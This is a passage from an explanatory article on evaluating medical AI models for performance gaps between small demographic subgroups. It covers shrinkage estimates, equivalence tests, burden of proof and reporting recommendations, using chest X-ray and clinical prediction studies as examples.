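If the FPR gaps came from encoders that had seen too few patients of some races, training on balanced data should reduce them. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 encoders of their own on MIMIC-CXR, some on the full 180,300 training images and some on a subset with 5,576 images from each of five racial categories. They also included an encoder with random weights. This gave another 299 models.

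| Encoder | Models with a significant racial FPR gap | Median gap within hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the full data | 146 of 156 | 8.9 points |
| Trained on race-balanced data | 75 of 78 | 9.6 points |
| Untrained | 13 of 13 | 9.3 points |

The pooled FPR gap changed significantly in 15 of 78 direct comparisons between balanced and unbalanced pretraining, growing in seven and shrinking in eight. Removing words about race, sex and age from the reports used to train some encoders made no significant difference. None of the 299 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC within either hospital.

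The result for the untrained encoder suggests that the gap does not originate in what encoders learn. But the researchers balanced only the pretraining data. They fitted every model's final logistic regression on unbalanced data and set every threshold on unbalanced validation data. The experiment therefore does not show that balancing the labelled training data, as Larrazabal and colleagues did when they varied the imbalance, would fail to close the gap.

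The models also differ from those a hospital would use. Developers usually fine-tune the whole network for the task and choose a threshold for a clinical purpose, whereas these encoders stayed fixed and every threshold was set to target 80% sensitivity. Two of the public encoders were pretrained on many of the test images, but leaving them out did not change the main result.

### Lower AUROC for women in CheXpert

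Rafferty and Rajan reached a different conclusion about sex. They trained a network on each of three datasets and averaged the AUROC over six labels. In CheXpert, the average was 0.798 for women and 0.853 for men, a gap they connect to the male majority in their data. Their other two datasets do not support this explanation.

| Dataset | Share of women | AUROC, women | AUROC, men |
|---|---|---|---|
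| CheXpert | 34% | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| NIH | 45% | 0.901 | 0.933 |
| PadChest | 53% | 0.913 | 0.958 |

Women are the majority in PadChest, yet the gap is nearly as large as in CheXpert. Something other than the proportion of women must cause the gap in PadChest, and it may also contribute to the gap in CheXpert.

Rafferty and Rajan give no confidence intervals or statistical tests for these gaps, and they trained each network once. They kept only X-rays taken from back to front and discarded many common cases, which left 14,180 CheXpert images. They used a tenth of these for testing, including about 490 images of women. Rare labels add noise because all six labels count equally in the average. PadChest had only 48 images of collapsed lungs, so about five would have been in the test set, divided between women and men.

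Larger tests on CheXpert have found almost no difference in performance between women and men. Glocker and colleagues used 38,240 test images and report an AUROC of 0.87 for both sexes for "no finding", and 0.87 for women and 0.86 for men for pleural effusion. Bissoto and colleagues used 22,281 test images and report an AUROC of 0.85 for women and 0.86 for men for an enlarged heart. Men were the majority in both studies.

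None of the 117 models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested on CheXpert had a significant AUROC gap between the sexes. When they averaged the gaps within hospitals, the typical critical value was 0.035, so they would probably have detected a consistent gap of 0.055. The smaller study's selection of images may have created a real gap that the full dataset lacks, or its result may be largely chance. In PadChest, the few significant gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues found for an enlarged heart favoured women, the opposite of the smaller study's result.

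## What to do when a subgroup is too small

An evaluator with only ten positive cases in a subgroup can look for more patients, merge the subgroup with a similar one, or use other patients' results to make the estimate less variable. Finding more patients is best when possible, because the other two methods replace missing data with assumptions.

### Putting scarce patients in the test set

The evaluator can draw a fixed number of test patients from each group instead of splitting at random. Sutariya and Petersen did this with 35 positives for each label in each racial group. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) uses the same design with four racial groups, which gives 1,430 test images and leaves 34,400 for training.

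Thirty-five positive cases still give a rough estimate of sensitivity. With that many in each of two groups and a sensitivity of about 80%, the minimum detectable difference between the groups is 27 percentage points.

Oversampling also makes the overall results unrepresentative. Sutariya and Petersen's model had an average AUROC of 0.84 on the validation split and 0.79 on the test set, a drop they expected because they had built the test set to be diverse and difficult. Results within a group can also shift. Only one of the 11 labels is "no finding", so most test patients without fluid around the lungs have some other disease, and the false positive rate for fluid may differ from the rate among the hospital's usual patients.

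Weighting can recover the population figures if the evaluator knows how many patients each test patient represents. Suppose a hospital has 1,700 White and 100 Black positives, and the test set includes 100 of each. The model flags 80 of the White positives and 60 of the Black ones, so its unweighted sensitivity is 70%. If each White positive counts 17 times and each Black positive once, sensitivity is (1,360 + 60) / 1,800, or 79%, which estimates the figure for the whole hospital. This estimate is only about as precise as one from 110 randomly sampled positives, because the White patients determine nearly all of it.

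Balancing an existing test set is less useful. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) resamples its test images until the demographic groups are equally large, keeping disease prevalence unchanged. Repeating or discarding patients makes no group's estimate more precise, and discarding them can greatly shrink the test set. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) describes a test set drawn from a large Stanford collection, balanced by race and gender, and limited to images showing exactly one disease. Only 450 images remained, 90 for each of five diseases. That leaves about 45 images of women per disease, before any division by race.

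Another hospital can supply test patients without taking any from training. The preprocessing study also tested its models on 51,627 X-rays from Stanford, one per patient. To avoid confusing differences between hospitals with differences between groups, the evaluator should measure the disparity within each hospital and then average the results. If three hospitals each had 170 White and 10 Black positive cases, averaging would cut the minimum detectable difference in sensitivity from 36 percentage points at one hospital to 21 across all three. However, the average can hide a model's failure at a single hospital. The hospitals must also record race in compatible categories.

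### Dividing scarce patients between training and testing

Moving more of a dataset's patients into the test set leaves fewer for training. Where Sutariya and Petersen had fewer than 35 positive cases for a combination of race and label, they put all of them in the test set, leaving none for training. A poor result for such a combination might therefore come from the split, and a model trained on all the patients might do better.

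Suppose a dataset has 50 positive cases from a subgroup, and the test set has 170 from the comparison group. If the developer trains on 40 of the 50 and tests on ten, the minimum detectable difference is 36 percentage points. Splitting the 50 evenly lowers it to 24. There is no rule for how much training data to give up for a more sensitive comparison. In the heart-scan experiment by Lee and colleagues, the first few dozen Black people in the training data brought most of the benefit, which suggests keeping at least some of a scarce group for training.

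A hospital that buys a finished model can test it on all its labelled patients except those it needs for setting a threshold, because it doesn't have to reserve any for training.

### Testing every patient once

Cross-validation partly avoids the trade-off. The developer divides the patients into, say, five parts and trains five models, leaving out a different part each time, then tests each model on the part left out. This gives one prediction for every patient. In TMED-2, the heart-ultrasound dataset, the developer could test on all 27 scans of Black patients instead of the four or five in a single test set. At a true AUROC of 0.90, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.06 for the 16 scans with stenosis and 11 without, compared with 0.16 for three scans with stenosis and two without.

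The pooled result describes a way of training models rather than the one model that a hospital will use. The pooled AUROC also compares some sick patients scored by one model with healthy patients scored by another, so it will usually be too low if one of the five models gives everyone higher scores. Calculating the AUROC within each part avoids this, but the AUROC for Black patients can't be calculated in a part that has no Black patients without stenosis. For sensitivity, the developer can choose a separate threshold for each model, using only that model's training data.

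Movva and colleagues instead trained and tested their models on 1,000 random splits of the same data, and took their 95% intervals from the spread of the results. Repeating the split makes the average more stable but does not add patients, and the spread depends on the size of the test set. If each patient's score stayed the same across splits, the spread would be twice the standard error of the average score over all patients when a fifth of them are in the test set, but a third of that standard error when nine tenths are.

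### Merging categories

If there are no more patients to find, the evaluator can combine small groups. Licoppe and colleagues reduced the 33 race entries in the Boston emergency data to five by keeping the first word of each. To balance the group sizes in chest X-ray data from the same hospital, *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) compares only "white" with "non-white" patients and discards everyone recorded as "other".

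Some researchers leave out the smallest groups. *Derivation of a clinical decision rule for termination of resuscitation*, a study of 22,697 children with cardiac arrest, excludes two transgender children from its comparison by gender because so small a group would risk overgeneralisation. That is reasonable with only two children, but it leaves the rule's performance for transgender children unknown.

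Merging subgroups improves precision but can hide the disparity that the audit is meant to detect. Suppose one group has 10 positives and a true sensitivity of 60%, and another has 20 positives and a true sensitivity of 90%. Their standard errors are about 15 and 7 points. The merged group has 30 positives, a sensitivity of 80% and a standard error of about 7 points. If sensitivity is also 80% for White patients, the merged comparison will show no disparity, although the model misses four in ten sick patients in the first group.

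In the emergency data, Movva and colleagues found that performance often varied more within the broad racial groups than between them. A single figure for Hispanic patients hides the fact that their model predicted hospital admission less well for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, but better for Salvadoran patients.

Part of this variation comes from the measures. Movva and colleagues compared these groups by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on prevalence, and many of the outlying groups also had unusual outcome rates. In all 12 combinations of the four broad groups and three outcomes, at least one finer group had a significantly different false positive rate from its broad group. At least one finer group had a significantly different AUROC in only six of the combinations. Those six still show that the model ranks patients better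 in some of the finer groups than in others.

An evaluator should merge groups only if there is reason to think the model performs similarly for them, and should decide this before seeing the results. A shared census category is a weak reason. Movva and colleagues found that the link between patients' characteristics and the outcome differed between the finer groups within every broad group, both for admission and for early death or intensive care. But data on finer groups are often missing. In this study, 92% of White patients and 83% of Black patients gave only a broad category.

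### Shrinking an estimate towards the overall result

A shrinkage estimate keeps the subgroup separate but moves its result towards the result for everyone. The less data the subgroup has, the further the estimate moves. In its simplest form,

estimate = overall + w × (observed − overall), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ is the standard error of the subgroup's result and τ is the typical distance between a subgroup's true performance and the average.

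Suppose overall sensitivity is 80% and the model flags six of ten Black patients with the condition. The sampling variance σ² is about 0.80 × 0.20 / 10 = 0.016. If subgroups' true sensitivities typically differ from the average by 5 points, τ² is 0.0025 and w is 0.14. The estimated sensitivity for Black patients is then 80 − 0.14 × 20, or about 77%. The table shows how this estimate changes with more patients or a larger τ when the observed sensitivity stays at 60%.

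| Typical true difference (τ) | 10 positives | 100 positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 77% | 68% |
| 10 points | 72% | 63% |

The evaluator has to estimate τ from the subgroups themselves, which works badly when there are few of them. In the earlier example with observed sensitivities of 80%, 60% and 75%, the correction by Lum and colleagues gave an estimate of zero for the true spread. A formula in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives just under 4 points. A hierarchical Bayesian model treats τ as unknown too and averages over its plausible values, so its intervals include the uncertainty about τ.

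### Regression models of subgroup performance

Subgroups shrink fastest when they combine several characteristics. Herlihy and colleagues describe a sample of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes that included 2,689 women but only six Hispanic women over 80. Their method estimates performance for such a group from an overall level plus separate adjustments for being Hispanic, being female and being over 80. Each adjustment draws on every patient with that characteristic. A further term allows the group's performance to differ from what the overall level and these adjustments predict, and a penalty keeps any term at zero unless the data support it.

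One study compared ways to estimate performance in small subgroups, using a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. It treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, which gave the true performance in each of 32 subgroups, and then estimated that performance from samples of 5,000. Regression and two simpler shrinkage methods were all much more accurate than estimating each subgroup separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The three methods performed similarly, so most of the gain came from shrinkage rather than the structure of the regression.

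The regression method's 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than standard intervals. A 20% reduction is equivalent to having about 56% more patients, which helps, but it would only make ten positives equivalent to 16. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant variation between subgroups in AUROC or in the share of positives missed. They attribute the lack of significant variation in missed positives to small samples.

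### Can shrinkage hide a failing group?

Shrinkage assumes that the groups are similar, which is what an audit is supposed to check. If the true sensitivity for Black patients were 50%, the shrunken estimate from ten positives with τ at 5 percentage points would average 76%. An evaluator would then report a small shortfall even though the model misses half the sick patients in that group.

Statisticians have studied this problem more thoroughly in drug trials, where researchers estimate a treatment's effect in many small subgroups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that regulatory guidance proposes shrinkage for these estimates. It also cites evidence from pairs of identical trials that shrinkage estimates can predict subgroup effects better than standard estimates do.

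In *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*, Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues (2024) simulated trials with 1,000 patients and 25 subgroups. In one scenario, the drug worked in every subgroup except one, and they counted how often that subgroup had the worst estimated effect.

| Method | Correctly identified the subgroup |
|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 51% |
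| Ridge | 20% |
| Horseshoe | 65% |

Ridge shrinkage penalises large differences heavily, so it mostly hid the exception. The horseshoe method assumes that most differences are close to zero but a few may be large, and it leaves the large ones mostly intact. The horseshoe did better than no shrinkage because it shrank the estimates for the other subgroups, which were often worse by chance when left unshrunk.

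This is a good reply to the objection, but it has limits. In subgroups whose true effect differed from the average, the horseshoe's 95% intervals contained that effect only 89% of the time on average, and 78% in the worst case. Even the smallest subgroup had about 150 patients. With ten positives, even a large true difference is hard to tell from noise, and any method that shrinks noise will shrink the difference too.

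Wolbers and colleagues recommend reporting shrunken estimates alongside the usual raw estimates, which also suits an audit. The shrunken estimate is the better guess if groups are mostly alike, and the raw estimate with its wide interval shows how badly the model might be failing.

### A test that adapts to group size

The size-adaptive test that Ferrara and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 uses different statistics for large and small groups. For sensitivity, the evaluator counts the flagged and missed positives in the subgroup and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, the test uses the normal approximation. If any is smaller, it uses a Bayesian estimate:

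1. Add one to each of the four counts. This is the prior, which stands for what the evaluator assumes before seeing the data.
2. Draw thousands of pairs of true sensitivities that are plausible given these counts, and calculate the gap for each pair.
3. Take the middle 95% of the gaps. The disparity is significant if this range excludes zero.

In the running example, the model flags six of the ten Black positives and 151 of the 190 others. The smallest count is the four Black positives it misses, so the Bayesian estimate applies. The estimate ranges from sensitivity about 49 percentage points lower for Black patients to about 5 points higher, and the disparity is not significant.

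Unlike shrinkage, this default prior does not use data from other patients. It moves the sensitivity for Black patients from 60% to 58%, towards 50% and away from the overall figure. Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on the training data, and found that the choice matters a lot in tiny groups. For two people in a census dataset, the normal approximation gave an implausibly narrow range for the gap, from −20.4 to −19.2 points. The default prior gave −19 to +49 points, and one of the priors based on training data gave −24 to +1. For a group of 210, the default prior and the normal approximation differed by less than a point.

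The cut-off of 30 is not critical. On the census data, the number of disparities found was almost the same for any cut-off from 10 to 1,000. Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on data about income, criminal justice, credit and school performance, so how it performs on clinical data is unknown. They stress that it gives more consistent results than a fixed limit of 10 points. For one small group, the fixed limit indicated unfairness in about half of 20 random splits, while their test found no significant disparity in any. This consistency may only mean that the group was too small for the test to detect a disparity.

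*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the test into a score that counts only the part of a disparity that chance cannot explain, measured as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. A gap with an interval from 4 to 8 points scores 4, and the 20-point gap above for Black patients scores 0. The score stops developers from altering a model to fix noise, but a developer who relies on it alone can ignore every group too small for a significant result.

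Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, raise a similar objection to an older criterion, which multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population and limits the product. If the limit is 1 point, a group that makes up 85% of patients may have a gap of at most 1.2 points, but a group that makes up 5% may have a gap of 20. They argue that a fairness standard should not be lower for disadvantaged groups, which are often small in the data. The criterion also discourages developers from collecting more data on a small group, because the allowed gap shrinks as the group's share grows.

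### Using patients without a diagnosis

Hospitals often have thousands of unlabelled patients, whose data a model can score but whose true diagnosis nobody has checked. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) describes a method called Infairness that uses these patients. In each group, the evaluator uses the labelled patients to fit a regression that estimates the probability of disease from the model's score and other facts such as age and insurance. The evaluator then uses the regression to estimate that probability for each unlabelled patient.

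Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 unlabelled patients. If the regression gives the flagged patients an average probability of 50% and the rest 5%, the expected number of positives is 100 + 40 = 140. The model flagged 100 of these, so its estimated sensitivity is 100 / 140, or 71%.

A wrong regression could bias this result, so Gao and Gronsbell include the model's score and its decision to flag or not among the predictors. Among labelled patients, the average estimated probability then matches the true share who are ill, both for those the model flagged and for those it did not. The estimated sensitivity approaches the true value as the labelled sample grows, even if the rest of the regression is wrong. An older method without this safeguard gave narrow but misleading intervals. In one simulation, its 95% intervals contained the true disparity about 70% of the time with 400 labelled patients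 and less than 40% with 1,000.

Gao and Gronsbell applied Infairness to a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries. They had 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients, and compared White patients with all others. Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated disparities in sensitivity and false positive rate by at least 43.5%, which makes the confidence intervals about a quarter narrower. Without it, the same precision would have required about 1.8 times as many labelled patients. Neither disparity was statistically significant with any method.

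The gain is valuable where labels are expensive, but the method helps little with the smallest groups. Only about 235 of the labelled patients were not White, and the method fits a separate regression in each group, for which ten positives are too few. In a simulation with 100 labelled patients, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should, and using the labelled patients alone was no better.

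The method also assumes that the labelled patients are a random sample, at least within each group. If patients have a diagnosis only because a doctor decided to test them, the evaluator must first weight them to account for how likely they were to be tested.

### Synthetic patients

Generative models can produce any number of artificial X-rays or health records to fill a small subgroup, but a model whose training data include only ten sick Black patients has no direct information about how the disease looks in other Black patients. With 1,000 synthetic positives, the standard error of sensitivity would appear to be 1.3 points, but this figure does not account for differences between synthetic and real patients.

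A model that generates synthetic cases for a small subgroup may fill gaps in that subgroup's data with patterns from other groups. This borrows information, as shrinkage does, but the evaluator cannot see how much it borrows. Gao and Gronsbell mention a method by van Breugel and colleagues that adds generated cases to the labelled test data, and note that it does not use unlabelled patients.

Researchers also use synthetic patients for training, which is easier to justify because they can then test the model on real patients. *CIPHER* (2026) trains diagnostic models on synthetic images and measures the AUROC for each age and racial group on test cases, including 8,347 X-rays from a different hospital. A smaller disparity between groups in such a test would support the use of synthetic training data, but it would not show that synthetic patients can replace real ones in an audit. For now,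 synthetic patients are better suited to finding possible failures, which the evaluator can then look for in real patients.

### Evidence about how the model and data were made

When a subgroup is too small for any statistic to settle whether a model fails it, the evaluator can still look for reasons to expect failure, starting with the information the model uses. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2023), in *Race Corrections in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities*, point out that hospitals document family history of cancer less reliably for Black patients, so family history may predict their cancers less well. An evaluator therefore has reason to suspect that a cancer model that relies on family history performs worse for Black patients, even if its test set includes only a handful of Black patients with cancer.

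Emergency models often use the urgency score that a nurse assigns when a patient arrives. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* reports that triage accuracy differed significantly by race at one centre. Movva and colleagues found that, within three of the four broad groups, the same urgency score corresponded to different risks for different finer groups. Both findings come from far larger samples than most audits have, and they apply to any model in a similar hospital that depends heavily on this score.

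Measuring devices can also introduce errors. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, more often read too high in people with darker skin. A model that uses these readings may underestimate how ill such patients are. The evaluator can check which devices supplied the data and how accurate they are in each group.

Labels need the same scrutiny. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias in AI* compares matched White and Black emergency patients and finds that their rates of laboratory testing differed. If a dataset counts untested patients as healthy, it will miss more disease in the group with fewer tests, and the sensitivity measured for a subgroup will cover only patients whose disease doctors looked for. The algorithm that predicted health costs instead of need had a similar flaw, which people could have suspected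 by checking what its label measured, even with no test patients.

A clinician can also review the cases that the model missed. If it missed four of ten Black patients with the condition, and all four had X-rays from the same portable machine, the machine is a more likely explanation than race. Four cases are too few to prove this, but the evaluator can test it next.

None of this evidence shows how large a disparity is. To measure that, the hospital has to keep recording the model's predictions and the patients' eventual diagnoses after it starts using the model. A subgroup that starts with ten positives and gains ten a year will take nine years to reach 100.

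## Reporting and judging a subgroup result

An audit produces an estimated disparity with a confidence interval. To judge the result, the evaluator must also choose a margin, the largest acceptable disparity, before seeing the data. The audit can then show a disparity, show that any disparity is smaller than the margin, or be inconclusive.

### Reading the interval

Suppose the margin for sensitivity is 10 percentage points. The table shows how to interpret five possible intervals for the gap (sensitivity for White patients minus sensitivity for Black patients).

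| Interval for the gap | Result |
|---|---|
| 12 to 24 points | A disparity larger than the margin |
| 3 to 18 points | A disparity, which may or may not exceed the margin |
| 2 to 7 points | A disparity, but a small one |
| −4 to 5 points | Any disparity is small |
| −1 to 45 points | No answer |

The last row is the earlier example in which the model flagged 136 of 170 White positives and six of ten Black positives. Its 90% interval combines the Wilson intervals of the two groups. Many papers would describe both of the last two rows as "no significant difference", but only the fourth row is evidence that the model works about equally well for both groups.

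A statistically significant gap can also be too small to matter. In the published studies that Lotfinia and colleagues retested, the only significant AUROC gap was 0.014, between women and men. For a gap of that size to be significant, its standard error must be about 0.007 or less, so the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 0.03.

Even a clear result applies only to the label, measure and patients tested. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, point out that the algorithm that predicted health costs would have passed an audit of its cost predictions. If it had predicted medical need instead, they add, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Collins and colleagues object to calling a model "validated" just because someone has run a validation study, since performance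 varies between places and over time. The same objection applies to calling a model "fair" after one audit.

### Testing for equivalence

A conventional test starts from the assumption that there is no disparity and keeps it unless the data contradict it. Statisticians call this starting assumption the null hypothesis. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the disparity is at least as large as the margin. The usual version, known as TOST (two one-sided tests), works like this for a margin of 10 points:

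1. Test at the 5% level whether the gap is below +10 points.
2. Test at the 5% level whether the gap is above −10 points.
3. If both tests are significant, conclude that the gap is smaller than the margin in either direction.

This amounts to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −10 and +10 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate, one at each end of the interval.

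If the true sensitivity is s in both groups, an equivalence test with 80% power needs

positives per group = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × s(1 − s) / margin²

The 1.645 is the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the 1.282 sets the power. The 1.282 is larger than the 0.84 in the earlier formulas because the estimate can be too far off in either direction, so each side gets half of the 20% risk of failure. For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of 10 points, the formula gives 8.57 × 0.32 / 0.01, or about 274 positives per group. A 5-point margin requires four times as many, about 1,100.

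With 274 positives per group, the gap has a standard error of 3.4 points, and its 90% interval extends 5.6 points to either side. The interval therefore stays within the margin only if the observed gap is at most 4.4 points. If there is no true gap, 80% of test sets will meet this condition. If the true gap is 3 points, which is well within the margin, only about 64% will.

No result from the test set of 2,000 patients could pass such a test. The standard error is 13 points, so the 90% interval extends 21 points to either side. Even if the observed sensitivities were identical, the interval would include a gap of twice the margin. If 85% of patients are White, 5% are Black and 10% have the disease, a random sample would need 29,000 patients to include the required 145 or so Black patients with the disease. A margin of 5 points would require 116,000 patients.

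An evaluator who only wants to rule out worse performance in the smaller group can run only the first of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test. It needs 198 positives per group for a margin of 10 points. However, it would not reveal a model that works much worse for the larger group.

Setting the margin requires a judgement about harm. With a margin of 10 points, a model could miss up to 100 more of every 1,000 sick Black patients than of every 1,000 sick White patients and still count as equivalent. Singh and colleagues suggest that auditors could base the tolerated gap on the disparity that existed before the model, such as that in standard care. This would stop a model from widening the disparity, but it would also accept that disparity as the standard. The evaluator should at least publish the reason for the margin, because any model will pass if the margin is wide enough.

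### Who has to prove what

The choice of null hypothesis determines who loses when the data are inconclusive. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who assumes a model is fair until the data prove otherwise, and a "pessimist", who makes the opposite assumption. They apply both views to the requirement that a model reach a minimum level of performance in every group.

Suppose the minimum sensitivity is 70%. The next table shows how many positives the model must miss or catch to satisfy each condition under exact one-sided tests at the 5% level.

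| Positives in the group | Optimist rejects the model | Neither can prove the case | Pessimist accepts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or fewer caught | 5 to 9 caught | All 10 caught |
| 100 | 61 or fewer | 62 to 77 | 78 or more |
| 1,000 | 675 or fewer | 676 to 724 | 725 or more |

With 1,000 positives, the two disagree only when sensitivity is within about 2.5 points of the minimum. With ten positives, they disagree about nearly every result a reasonable model could produce, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting assumption.

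Rules that require statistical significance do not always specify the null hypothesis. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires bias audits to be "statistically significant" without specifying one. The paper treats the choice of null hypothesis as a legal presumption. If the null hypothesis is that the algorithm complies, the auditor has to prove a violation, and if it is that the algorithm does not comply, the provider has to prove compliance.

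*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) argues that the burden of proof should fall on the firm, because the firm controls the system. It covers insurance and credit, where datasets are so large that a conventional test detects even negligible gaps and a fair firm can never prove that it is fair. Small clinical subgroups have the opposite problem, but the case for an equivalence test holds there too. Singh and colleagues consider the conventional test suitable for external audits, which aim to show that a model is unfair, and suggest that a developer's internal audit might swap the hypotheses to conclude that the model is fair.

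### What each choice costs patients

Requiring statistical significance before acting can leave models that fail small groups in use. If a model's true sensitivity in a group is 50%, a significance test on ten patients with the condition will detect that it is below the 70% minimum only 38% of the time. The other 62% of the time, the model stays in use and misses half of the group's sick patients. With 100 patients who have the condition, the test would detect the failure 99% of the time, so the rule also gives developers who don't want to find such failures a reason to test on fewer patients.

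The pessimist's rule reverses the incentive, because a model can be cleared only with more data. But good models can also fail under it. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass only 11% of the time when tested on ten positive cases, compared with 74% of the time on 100. For a group as small as the four American Indian patients in MIMIC-IV-ECHO, a hospital might never collect enough cases, and a strict rule would then keep that group from benefiting from a useful model indefinitely.

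Those who insist on significance reply that acting on noise also does harm. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses the term "fairness overfitting" for training that lowers a model's overall performance to remove disparities that exist only in the sample. Changing a threshold can do similar harm. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, but by chance it flags only six of the ten Black positives. The developer lowers the threshold for Black patients until it flags eight. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, this would typically raise the true sensitivity for Black patients to about 88% and the false positive rate to about 17%. In 1,000 Black patients, 100 of them sick, the model would find about 8 more cases and raise about 65 more false alarms, each of which might lead to a scan or a biopsy. If that trade is worthwhile,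 it is equally worthwhile for White patients, whose threshold the developer did not change.

Using a fixed limit instead of a significance test does not solve the problem. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a group's rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If a model's sensitivity is 80% for White patients, the limit for Black patients is 64%. If its true sensitivity is also 80% for Black patients, a sample of ten Black patients with the condition will still show a violation 12% of the time. If its true sensitivity for Black patients is only 60%, a sample of that size will show no violation 38% of the time.

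Both sides fear a real error, and with ten positives no rule avoids both. It is better to record that the audit was inconclusive. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* does this with a formal verdict of "Insufficient Information", followed by more data collection. Whether patients should have the model in the meantime depends on their alternative. If doctors without it would catch about half the cases, withholding a model that probably catches 80% is likely to harm the group the rule is meant to protect. If a good test already exists, waiting does little harm. Evidence about how the model and its data were made can also change the decision.

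### What a report should contain

The next table lists what a report needs to include so that readers can judge the result, with entries for the Black patients in the 2,000-patient example. The last four entries in the right-hand column are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Patients, positives and negatives in each split | Test split: 100, 10 and 90 (and the same for training and validation) |
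| Performance, with counts and a 95% interval | Sensitivity 60%, 6 of 10 (31% to 83%) |
| Disparity, with a 95% interval | 20 points lower than for White patients (from 49 lower to 4 higher) |
| Minimum detectable difference | 36 points |
| Number of comparisons, and any correction | Five, all planned and all reported, with Holm's correction |
| Missing or unclear categories | 40 patients with no recorded race, counted under "Others" |
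| Groups left out, and why | American Indian patients: three in the test split, no positives |
| Margin and conclusion | 10 points; no answer |

The report should also state the decision threshold, who recorded race and sex and how, and how many images or visits each patient contributed.

Counts are the most useful entry because other researchers can use "6 of 10", but not "60%" alone, to calculate an interval, repeat the test or combine the result with those of other hospitals. Some data owners forbid publishing very small counts because they might identify patients. In that case, the report can give "fewer than ten" along with the interval.

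Groups left out need their own line because readers can easily miss their absence. A table with rows for White, Black and Asian patients looks complete to a reader who does not know that the hospital also treats American Indian patients.

The conclusion should state how the data limit what can be concluded. "The test set had ten positive cases among Black patients, too few to determine whether the model detects disease less often in this group" is accurate, while "We found no significant racial bias" describes the same result in a way that will mislead most readers.

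### Four patients aged 40 or over

A perfect subgroup score can be almost uninformative. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* reports an accuracy of 1.000 for patients aged 40 or over, but there were only four of them, and none had responded to the drug. Non-responders are the positive class, so the model's sensitivity was also 1.000, with a Wilson interval from 51% to 100%. Specificity and AUROC are undefined because the group had no negatives.

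The four correct answers may not reflect skill. Of the 319 patients in the whole study, 12 were diagnosed at 40 or later, and ten of those were non-responders. Age at diagnosis is one of the model's five predictors, and a model that flagged everyone in this age band as a non-responder would also have scored 1.000.

The paper rightly gives this group of four as a reason it can draw no definitive conclusions about fairness, and calls the subgroup results "hypothesis-generating". The table also gives the number of patients and non-responders in every subgroup, so readers can see the problem.

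The study gives no intervals for the subgroups, which would have helped with the comparison by sex. The model's sensitivity was 14 points higher for women, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from 28 points higher for men to 46 points higher for women. The subgroup results come from the validation split of 97 patients, because the later test set had only 43. The researchers had used the validation split to help choose the model, so these results may somewhat overstate its performance. The study did not list ethnicity among the data it collected, which rules out an audit by ethnic group.

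### Reporting guidelines and practice

The Crohn's disease study followed TRIPOD+AI, a checklist published in 2024 for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. Researchers using it should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones, and justify their sample size, but there is no minimum number of patients per subgroup. A paper can therefore follow the subgroup guidance and still have far too few patients to support any conclusions about those subgroups, although wide confidence intervals would show this.

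The STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus also published in 2024, ask the creators of health datasets to describe who is in the data, who is missing and how they recorded personal characteristics. They also ask people who build or test models on the data to identify groups at risk of harm and compare performance between them. With such a description of the dataset, an evaluator could fill in much of a count table before requesting access.

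Studies often do not follow this advice. In Talwar and colleagues' review of rheumatoid arthritis research, three of 52 papers assessed performance by sex. Lotfinia and colleagues gathered 22 imaging studies with subgroup results, but only nine gave enough data to test the gaps between subgroups. That sample was not random, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that even studies with subgroup results often omit the counts. Collins and colleagues add that many validation studies are too small to estimate a model's performance precisely even for all patients together.

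Public information on authorised devices is even more limited. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of study patients. A manufacturer may have given the FDA more information than the summary contains, but a hospital choosing a device sees only what is public.

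### Rules in the United States and the European Union

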